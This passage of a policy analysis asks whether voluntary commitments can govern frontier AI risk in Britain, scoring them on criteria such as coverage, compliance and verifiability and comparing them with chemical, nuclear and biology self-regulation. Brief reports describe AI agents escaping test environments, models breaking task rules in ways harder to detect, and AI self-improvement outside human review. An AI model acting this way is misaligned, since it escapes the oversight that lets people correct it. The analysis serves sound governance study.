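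| Compliance | Do developers do what they promised? | Share of promised tests, reports and safeguards that they deliver on time | A developer releases a model without a promised safeguard |
| Verifiability | Can outsiders check? | Share of important safety claims that an independent body has tested with enough time and access | Officials have only the developer's word for a claim that safety depends on |
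| Durability | Will the measures survive competition? | Changes in safeguards, testing time and access after a rival's release | A developer weakens a safeguard to keep up with a rival |
| Speed | Can the measures keep pace with the technology? | Time needed to build a safeguard, compared with the time until the dangerous capability spreads | The capability spreads first |
| Recoverability | Can people contain or undo the harm if the measures fail? | Time needed to withdraw a model, repair systems and restore services in a drill | Nobody can recall the model or reverse the damage |

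Coverage matters most for deliberate misuse, as in the pathogen case, where one developer made no promise. Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from the three companies, but that increasingly capable open models from China are beyond the reach of British law. Coverage may therefore be good for risks that arise inside those three companies but poor for risks that arise wherever someone can download a model.

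Whether a response is sufficient depends on how much risk society will accept, and the first of the committee's ten gaps is that nobody has defined that level. The committee thinks government should set it, accountable to Parliament and informed by technical research. AISI wrote in a letter to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This doesn't prove that the techniques will fail, but anyone who calls them sufficient for the next generation of models is guessing.

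At the July hearing, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan denied that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, since testers can measure a model's capabilities without having time to confirm that its final safeguards work. Testing may also get harder. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that AISI's research suggests more capable models could break the rules of a task in ways that are harder to detect.

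A non-regulatory response can fail to last even when every company keeps its word. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models during 2026, and AISI had resumed its tests by October. This weakens Narayan's argument that the outcome matters more than the legal basis, because the outcome depended on another government's permission. But a British statute might not have helped, since American companies would still have had to obey the US government.

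In the same magazine, Narayan said that a government monitoring service had helped cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses in public systems from 50 days to eight. This is a good measure of speed. Officials could compare it with the time attackers need to exploit a weakness once a new model can find it, and eight days would still be too slow if attackers needed three.

Officials should apply the other criteria more strictly when a failure would be harder to reverse. A brief lapse may be tolerable if the developer can withdraw the model within an hour, but not if it has published the model's weights.

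High scores on some criteria cannot simply make up for low scores on others. Suppose measures cover the developers responsible for 90 percent of an accident risk, those developers comply 90 percent of the time, and compliance removes 80 percent of the risk. The measures then remove about 65 percent of the total risk (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). If the original risk was 1 percent a year, about 0.35 percent remains, just above the break-even probability in the first row of the earlier cost table. The measures could be far less effective against deliberate misuse, because attackers would move to developers they don't cover.

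The OECD's 2015 study *Industry Self-Regulation* has a shorter list of what success depends on: the strength of the commitments, how much of the industry they cover, how well participants keep them, and the consequences for those that do not. The first three correspond to adequacy, coverage and compliance. The fourth is a useful addition to the compliance test, since a promise that companies can break without consequences is unlikely to last. The study dealt mainly with consumer protection, where customers often notice a problem and a company can give refunds. Speed and recoverability matter more when the first serious failure could kill many people.

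The committee's ten gaps overlap with the seven criteria but serve a different purpose. Several of the gaps are a lack of legal powers, such as the power to demand access to a model or stop its release. A missing power is not enough to show that voluntary measures have failed. Officials would also need evidence that developers had refused access, or probably would when it mattered.

### The comparative condition

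Even when non-regulatory responses clearly fail one of the seven criteria, supporters of a rule must show that it would do better without unacceptable drawbacks. The UK conditions include this requirement, because under them an intervention must be targeted and there must be confidence that it would reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition.

The fairest comparison applies the same seven criteria to the proposed rule. A British safety standard might improve compliance among companies that sell in Britain, because breaking it would bring penalties. It would do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download. Both the voluntary measures and the national rule fail on coverage for that risk. Narayan concluded from this that Britain must prepare to withstand misuse, and cannot rely on assessing or stopping models.

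His conclusion is reasonable for models already in circulation but does not settle what to do about models that are not yet circulating. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in closed American models, a rule that delays their spread by a year could give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems. Officials should estimate the benefit of that delay before they reject such a rule as incomplete.

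The comparison also has to include the risk of disrupting what already works. Companies currently give AISI early access by agreement, and Narayan told MPs that officials should judge any change by whether it improves that access. A statutory duty might secure access that companies would otherwise withdraw, but it might also lead them to do only the legal minimum or delay releases in Britain. Officials can test for these negative effects by asking what access developers give now that they would not give under a duty.

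### What an incident-free record proves

The fact that nobody has ever caused a catastrophe with a developer's models is weak evidence that its safeguards are sufficient if catastrophes would be rare even without them.

Suppose catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn), which is 5 percent when λn is about 3. After n years without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/n, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing no catastrophes in that time.

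| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 900 | 0.0033 |

Three years without a catastrophe are too few to rule out an average rate of one a year. Ruling out the earlier break-even rate of 0.33 percent a year would take about 900 years without a catastrophe.

Pooling the records of several companies does not lower the upper bound on their combined rate of catastrophes. If five developers each go three years without a catastrophe, they have 15 developer-years between them, and the upper bound for each is about 0.2 catastrophes a year. The upper bound for all five together is therefore still about one a year.

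Years without a catastrophe provide some evidence that the risk is low. If officials think the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, three years without one would happen about 73 percent of the time in the first case and 99.7 percent in the second. After three such years, the officials should lower the probability they give to the 10 percent case only slightly, from 50 percent to about 42 percent.

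The formula also assumes a constant rate, which favors the developer. Records from 2024 concern models much weaker than those of 2026, and the next models may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so even a long record without incidents would reveal little about them.

A clean record can favor voluntary measures when the harm is normally frequent. If a type of fraud normally happens ten times a month, a month without it is strong evidence that something has changed, provided that victims notice and report it. Officials should therefore give a clean record much more weight for common harms than for rare ones.

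### Leading indicators and near misses

Officials cannot wait 900 years for evidence, so they need leading indicators, measurable signs that protection is weakening before serious harm occurs. Safety tests are the quickest source. The 3/n formula also applies to these tests, with n as the number of attempts instead of years. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 1 percent per attempt.

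That result is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who tried 300 times at a success rate of 1 percent would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may also use methods the testers never considered. The test is still far more informative than three years without an incident, and developers can repeat it for every model.

Other indicators could warn of failure on particular criteria:

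- If developers give independent testers fewer days with each successive model, verifiability is getting worse.
- If outsiders find more serious incidents than developers report themselves, compliance may be getting worse.
- If openly available models are catching up with the best closed ones, there is less time to prepare, and voluntary measures by a few leading companies will cover less of the risk.
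- If companies repeatedly revise their safety promises just before a release, durability is in doubt.

Near misses are events in which a safeguard failed but serious harm did not follow. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments partly fit this definition. Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than catastrophes. If 12 happened each year and one in 100 such events became a catastrophe, the expected rate would be 0.12 catastrophes a year. Nobody knows the true fraction for frontier AI, so near misses are better for showing whether safety is improving than for estimating absolute risk.

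Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that committee chair Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). This is worrying, but some of the increase could come from victims becoming better at recognizing AI or more willing to report it. The total also does not show which models the attackers used, so officials cannot tell from it which developer's safeguards failed. They would learn more if each report identified the model, the safeguard and how the attacker got around it.

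It matters who has to report incidents. In October Narayan proposed strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reported an objection from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, that the duty was still only under consideration and might apply to operators of essential services instead of AI companies. If it applied only to those operators, a hospital would have to report an attack on its computers, but a developer would not have to report that its model nearly escaped during a test, even though that report would give earlier warning.

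Some dangers may give no early warning. AISI warned in its letter that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. For that risk, officials would have to watch the conditions that make it possible, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems do and how much of that work people still review.

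### Failed, untried and unobservable measures

Officials often group together three situations that require different conclusions. A measure has failed if developers adopted it and it did not deliver the promised protection. For example, the 2024 finding about access to models showed that the institute did not get all the access companies had pledged. Such a failure is evidence against voluntary measures, though officials should still ask whether the pledge was unclear or a company ignored it.

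A measure that nobody has tried has no record of success or failure. Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how they manage risk. Until a company has allowed this on suitable terms, nobody can claim to know how well it works there. But waiting for a six-month trial would make little sense if a model with dangerous capabilities were due for release in two months.

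Sometimes a measure exists but nobody outside the company can tell whether it works. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. Officials who cannot see the evidence should count the measure as neither sufficient nor a failure, and should ask for confidential access. If the company refuses, the measure fails on verifiability, however good the safeguard may be.

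### Fixing triggers in advance

If officials choose the test after seeing the results, each side can argue for the standard that suits it. An if-then commitment avoids this only if it specifies what will be measured and by whom, the threshold, the response, the deadline and what happens if the results are unclear.

For the pathogen case, a government might announce that independent testers will measure how often novices complete a difficult laboratory step with and without a model's help. If the model doubles their success rate, every developer with an equally capable model must have effective safeguards within 60 days. If any developer misses that deadline, ministers will introduce a bill within the next 30 days. When the harm would be irreversible, an inconclusive test should count as crossing the threshold until a better test shows otherwise.

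A government's promise to legislate is itself a voluntary commitment, and Britain's unfulfilled promise of 2024 shows how easily it can lapse. If the government publishes the trigger for legislation, any delay is at least visible. Companies also have more reason to comply if they believe ministers will act.

Critics object that developers can manipulate thresholds. MPs heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. A developer could test a model without the tools that customers will later give it, or raise the threshold when a new model comes close to it. If the threshold is based on computing power, a company can train a model just below it. The British government proposed in 2024 to combine computing power with tests of capability and to adjust the thresholds as the technology changed. Using two measures makes evasion harder,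 but adjustable thresholds are easier to relax under pressure. Independent testers, unpublished test questions and a public explanation for every change would reduce manipulation but not eliminate it.

Officials can also choose a threshold that is reached too late. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every six months and a new law takes two years to pass and enforce. The capability will double four times in those two years, so it will be 16 times greater when the law takes effect than when it reached the threshold. For the law to be in force by the time the capability reaches the danger level, the threshold would have to be one-sixteenth of that level, when the danger may still look remote and the evidence is weakest.

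Early triggers will sometimes be false alarms, so the first responses should require few resources and be easy to reverse, such as additional testing or drafting a bill in case Parliament needs it. More restrictive measures can wait for a higher threshold, except when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

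## When self-regulation worked in other industries, and when it did not

Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules for its own members and checks whether they follow them. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and biologists have tried it, usually after an accident or a scare. Some of these efforts have run long enough for researchers to measure the results.

A common view is that self-regulation works when firms share a reputation, can observe one another and face a real prospect of government rules if voluntary measures fail. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, the business scholar Andrew King similarly writes that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

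*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main obstacles to self-regulation. Adverse selection occurs when the worst firms join to look respectable, moral hazard when members agree to the rules but don't follow them, and free riding when firms benefit from a reputation that other firms improved. A shared reputation therefore gives firms a reason both to start a program and to cheat once it exists.

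### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the big companies could not repair their reputations alone. In 1989 their American trade association launched the Responsible Care program and made it a condition of membership.

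The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

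King and Lenox tested the program on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members were larger and better known than other firms. They also polluted more than similar firms, which fits the prediction of adverse selection.

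Members then improved no faster than non-members. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, and in another, which compares each firm or facility with itself over time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, and its progress sped up after 1990, but members' progress did not. Because members' emissions did fall, the program would have looked successful without a comparison to non-members.

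Any such comparison is difficult because firms choose whether to join. If companies with stubborn pollution problems join to get help, the program looks worse than it is, and if companies that were about to clean up anyway join for the credit, it looks better. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

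They applied the method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals almost four years of that decline. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. If Dow does, the program would look better than it is, so a failure of this assumption cannot easily explain why members appeared to pollute more.

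The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier version of their paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that air pollution relative to plant size increased by 7 to 9 percent under some assumptions and did not change significantly under others. They found no average reduction in pollution from the program in either version.

Responsible Care failed on adequacy, because a company could follow the codes without polluting less. It also failed on compliance, because nothing happened to companies that ignored the codes. Coverage was a smaller problem, since members accounted for most of the chemical industry's output, though only about a third of its facilities.

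### The accident record

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matches each member plant with a similar non-member, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. Even by that estimate, the program saved $180 million a year.

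Responsible Care's apparent success with accidents is the strongest counterexample to the view that self-regulation needs outside checks and penalties, because the program had neither at the time. The theory about reputation and threats also looks incomplete, because the companies, their shared reputation and the threat of regulation were the same for accidents and pollution, yet the program seems to have worked only for accidents.

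The most likely explanation is who is harmed. An explosion can kill a company's workers, destroy its equipment and stop production, so the company gains from learning how its competitors prevent explosions, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbors. A program for sharing good practice can help when companies already want the result, but it may do little about harm that falls on others.

The larger estimate should be treated with caution because it assumes that pressure from pollution regulators pushed companies to join but did not otherwise make their plants safer. If managers who faced strict pollution inspectors became more careful about everything, the estimate would include some safety gains that came from the inspectors rather than from Responsible Care. The benefit may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no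 significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the program helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Adding third-party certification

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked the companies' claims. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, phoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about one in ten answered all nine, according to figures that Li and colleagues cite. The association added a review by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

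When the Duke Chronicle covered King and Lenox's research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with third-party verification. It also required companies to obtain independent certification for the whole program starting in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years.

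*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar design on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

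This is probably largely because auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, and a company can have a well-documented system and still have high emissions. Third-party certification improved verifiability, but only of management systems rather than results. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggested in the 2014 version of their paper that safety is in every plant's own interest, which would leave certification little to add.

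The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2 percent since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them had risen 14 percent. A year later the council reported a 6 percent fall since 2017. Nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits, but the figures are hard to interpret because neither summary compares members with non-members. King and Lenox showed that members' totals can be misleading on their own.

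### The 33/50 program and voluntary standards

Governments also run voluntary programs. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. It measured progress from 1988, so cuts made in the three years before the program existed counted toward its goals. The government was already phasing out two of the chemicals by law because they damage the ozone layer.

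Researchers still disagree about whether this 33/50 program achieved anything. Li and colleagues list several studies that found it effective, including Khanna and Damon (1999) and Bi and Khanna (2012). But Gamper-Rabindran (2006) weighted emissions by their effect on health and found that participants in several key industries did not reduce their emissions of the target chemicals relative to non-participants. Vidovic and Khanna also judged the program ineffective. Researchers disagree partly about what to measure, since a company that reduces only the milder chemicals can cut the tonnage it releases without cutting the harm.

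Evidence on other programs is also mixed. Li and colleagues cite one study that found no sign of better performance among ski resorts that joined an environmental program, and two in which facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced pollution more than others did. A 2008 meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, which pooled the results of earlier studies, concluded that participants in voluntary environmental programs did no better overall than non-participants. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list that meta-analysis among several studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and performance, and cite others that found a weak one. They suspect that the effect depends on how much a facility pollutes to begin with, which an average would hide.

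Any bias in the individual studies remains when a meta-analysis combines them, so pooling does not solve the problem that firms choose whether to join. The average is still a reasonable starting point for officials who know nothing else about a voluntary program, and it suggests that they should expect little from participation alone. For the 33/50 program, the decisive criterion was adequacy, and researchers could not agree on whether the program met it because the EPA had set its target in pounds released instead of harm prevented.

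### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry safety body, and the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO lists 27 members and says they support it because they recognize that one company's mistake affects them all. The standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the same idea.

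The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, follow-up, confidentiality, the personal involvement of chief executives, and insurance rates. Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO far more effective than the federal regulator, writes that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Operators also help pay for one another's accidents under the federal scheme that caps their liability, so each has a financial interest in how the others run their reactors.

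INPO's self-regulation is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor and can shut one down. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to close. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox add that nuclear power involved far fewer companies than chemicals, and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly loses few customers to a rival when it stops a reactor for repairs.

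INPO did best on coverage and compliance, because every operator belonged and a bad grade had consequences, and worst on verifiability. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition that wanted to close a reactor in New York, complained to a senator that INPO did not have to share its findings with the commission and prohibited their release to the public. Secrecy may make engineers more willing to admit mistakes, and it is tolerable here because the commission rates all reactors itself, so the public does not have to rely on INPO's word. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the commission put five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories for 2025.

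Nobody can say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO. All the operators joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same problem for concentrated industries. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The case history for INPO is persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than the statistics against Responsible Care.

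INPO's coverage of the industry may also be declining. For *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, E&E News asked companies developing new kinds of reactor whether they would join. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy made no commitment, and an adviser to Aalo said it first needed to know how the commission would oversee very small reactors. That answer shows how closely voluntary oversight depends on binding regulation. The industry has meanwhile asked for lighter regulation. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) proposed eliminating requirements the institute considers unnecessary. Some may well be unnecessary, but cuts that weakened the commission's power over individual plants would also weaken INPO.

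The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman Bill Reilly said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### Asilomar and the screening of DNA orders

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. Scientists appear to have respected the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued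 similar precautions as guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep its funding.

Asilomar did well on speed and compliance. The pause began before anyone was hurt. Compliance was easier because the pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and scientists would soon have noticed a colleague who published forbidden work. Little money was at stake, since the biotechnology industry barely existed. The moratorium is good evidence that researchers can stop briefly when they agree on a danger. It is weaker evidence that stopping prevented any harm, because the experiments proved much safer than many had feared.

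Companies that make DNA to order face a harder problem, because a customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both the sequences and the customers. Members are usually estimated to account for about 80 percent of the world market, but that figure comes from the consortium itself and has circulated for years. There seems to be no independent count of how much of the market screens its orders today.

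Even if the 80 percent figure is right, a determined attacker can look for a supplier in the remaining 20 percent. The checks can also fail. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The voluntary system therefore falls short on coverage and, at least at the time of that test, on adequacy. A careful supplier also pays for screening while its competitors do not, which puts durability at risk.

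### Evidence on the threat of regulation

The threat of regulation helps to start voluntary programs. Li and colleagues cite Barnett and King's finding that the danger of sanctions against the whole chemical industry rose after Bhopal and before Responsible Care began. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

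It is less clear whether the threat makes companies keep their promises. In the chemical industry, it produced a program that did not reduce pollution. King and Lenox suggest that the companies were protecting their reputation, and that a trade association can do this by trying to improve public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem. Overfishing eventually reduces fishermen's own catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company only if people find out and blame it.

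A simple calculation shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose regulation would cost each of N firms an amount R, keeping a promise costs a firm c, and one firm's lapse raises the chance of regulation by 1/N if outsiders notice it, which they do with probability d. A self-interested firm keeps its promise when

d × R / N > c

In an invented example where R is $100 million and c is $10 million, the threat works only with fewer than ten firms if outsiders notice every lapse, and fewer than five if they notice half. With 160 firms, roughly the membership of Responsible Care in 1996, the expected cost of a lapse is about $0.6 million even if outsiders notice every one. That is far less than c, so a firm gains by cheating.

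A penalty that falls on the firm that cheats does not shrink in this way. If F is the penalty, the firm keeps its promise when d × F > c, however many other firms there are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a single reactor is such a threat. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the code on the few that would otherwise free ride.

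The calculation leaves out differences in company size. A company like DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may keep its promises even while others cheat. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which enough firms keep their promises to make a program credible. The program can then survive without covering the firms most likely to cause harm.

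Governments can also tie a voluntary program to existing rules. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican program in which a company certified as "clean" can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. They add that regulators in Japan and Europe can encourage companies to adopt voluntary programs by threatening stricter rules. In these cases a company can see what it will gain or lose by its own decision.

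Hadfield and Freedman conclude in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance handles technical coordination well and needs the state for the rest. They cite American railroads, which agreed among themselves on standard time and track gauges, and FINRA, a private body that regulates thousands of brokerage firms under a federal agency. The railroads support only the first half of that conclusion, because a railroad that kept its own time would mostly have hurt itself. Freedman also has a stake in the argument, because he runs an organization that promotes licensed private checks on AI. But Hemphill and Longstreet (2023), who are much friendlier to self-regulation, also report in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* that researchers see its greatest potential where industry makes the rules and government oversees them.

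Hadfield and Freedman also warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules. If so, a program that looks successful removes the threat of such rules that made companies join, and officials who rely on that threat have to keep it credible after the program begins.

The common view therefore needs two changes. Observers have to be able to see the harm itself, since competitors and auditors can check companies' paperwork without learning anything about emissions. And threatening a whole industry works much less well than threatening the company that breaks its commitments. When companies lose heavily from their own failures, as with chemical accidents, self-regulation may help even without this kind of observation or threat.

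### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

| Case | Participants | Visibility of failure | Pace of change | Criteria that decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution | 130 to 160 firms | Public, through emissions reports required by law | Slow | Failed on adequacy and compliance |
| Responsible Care, accidents | The same firms | Immediate | Slow | Compliance, helped by self-interest |
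| 33/50 | About 1,300 companies | Public, through the same emissions reports | Slow | Adequacy disputed |
| INPO | 27 members | High for inspectors, low for the public | Slow | Passed on coverage and compliance |
| Asilomar | A small research community | High among scientists | Fast, but paused | Passed on speed and compliance |
| DNA screening | Dozens of suppliers | Low until misuse occurs | Fast | Failed on coverage and adequacy |
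| Frontier AI | A few leading developers, plus makers of open models | Depends on the harm | Very fast | Differs by risk |

Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI in number of firms. A few companies build the most capable models, and the public may well blame all of them for one company's disaster. But nobody can run a reactor without a license, while in most countries a company can train a model without anyone's permission. For misuse of models that anyone can download, the better comparison is DNA screening, which has gaps in coverage. Leading AI developers also compete directly for customers, so a developer that delays a model can lose business to rivals, a risk that a utility with a local monopoly did not face.

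Some AI failures resemble chemical accidents. A model that breaks into another company's computers leaves a victim who may complain, and a developer whose own systems fail has a reason to learn from its competitors. Self-regulation has a fair chance of working for these failures. Other failures, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, are harder to detect than pollution.

Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law already required both member and non-member plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. Frontier AI has no comparable public record of how often each developer's safeguards fail, so a voluntary program could do as badly as Responsible Care did without anyone being able to show it. Officials who want to test self-regulation fairly may therefore need to require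 reporting first.

The difference in speed is just as large. The chemical industry launched its program in 1989, added peer review in 1996 and finished its first round of independent certification in 2007. INPO took less than a year to set up, but its inspectors judged reactors that would run for decades with little change in design, and experienced operators already knew what good practice looked like. An inspector of AI companies would face new models every few months and much less agreement about which safeguards work.

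Asilomar was fast enough, and AI developers could copy its method by agreeing to pause one dangerous kind of work until they had worked out precautions. But AI developers would have far more to lose from a pause than the biologists did in 1974. The biologists' main funder also made the precautions a condition of its grants within about 16 months of the conference. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, who may prefer that the work continue.

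## Customers, reputation and investors

Frontier AI developers compete for money from customers and investors, who could make these companies safer without a new law by favoring the careful ones. Employees and the public can apply similar pressure because developers also need skilled staff and a good reputation. Zhang expects that under enough market pressure, AI companies will voluntarily keep making their systems less risky.

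### How the pressure works

A customer can reward safety only if it can tell which developers are safer, cares enough to act on the difference and is able to switch. Its business must also be large enough that losing it would matter to the developer. Employees, investors and the public face similar conditions, but they have different powers and need different information.

| Group | How it can reward safety | What it must be able to observe | What it usually sees |
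|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from the safer developer or demand safeguards in the contract | How often each model fails, leaks data or assists misuse | Failures in their own use, but little about misuse by others |
| The public | Avoid a careless developer, or urge businesses and politicians to act | Which developer caused an incident and whether it was careless | Incidents that a victim or developer has disclosed |
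| Employees | Refuse work, speak out or leave | Test results, internal warnings and the reasons for release decisions | More than outsiders, though often only for their own team |
| Investors | Pay more for shares in the safer developer or vote against its managers | The chance of an expensive accident and the company's share of the cost | Accounts and the risks that the law requires a company to disclose |

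Customers have the strongest reason to pay for safety that protects them. If a model deletes a company's files or leaks its plans to a competitor, the company notices and can switch suppliers. Many businesses therefore ask cloud suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines how the supplier protects customers' data. American federal agencies generally require cloud services to pass a security review called FedRAMP. Neither check is designed to test whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

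A safeguard against using a model to make pathogens protects people who have no contract with the developer. Customers gain almost nothing from it, and may lose a little if the model also refuses some legitimate biology questions. A cheaper model without the safeguard could look to them like the better product.

Some safety work protects both customers and third parties. A company that gives an AI agent access to its computers does not want the agent to break into someone else's, if only because the company could be sued. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on tests of whether it follows people's intentions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and avoiding "laziness" on difficult tasks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise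 Growth* (2026). Customers care about both, so competition gives developers some reason to get the balance right.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how strong the pressure has to be. Two developers with equally capable models can each test thoroughly or release early. The numbers are invented and represent each developer's profit.

| | B tests thoroughly | B releases early |
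|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 14 by releasing early and only 10 by testing. If B releases early, A gets 7 by doing the same and only 4 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing early, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 7, although each would have got 10 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

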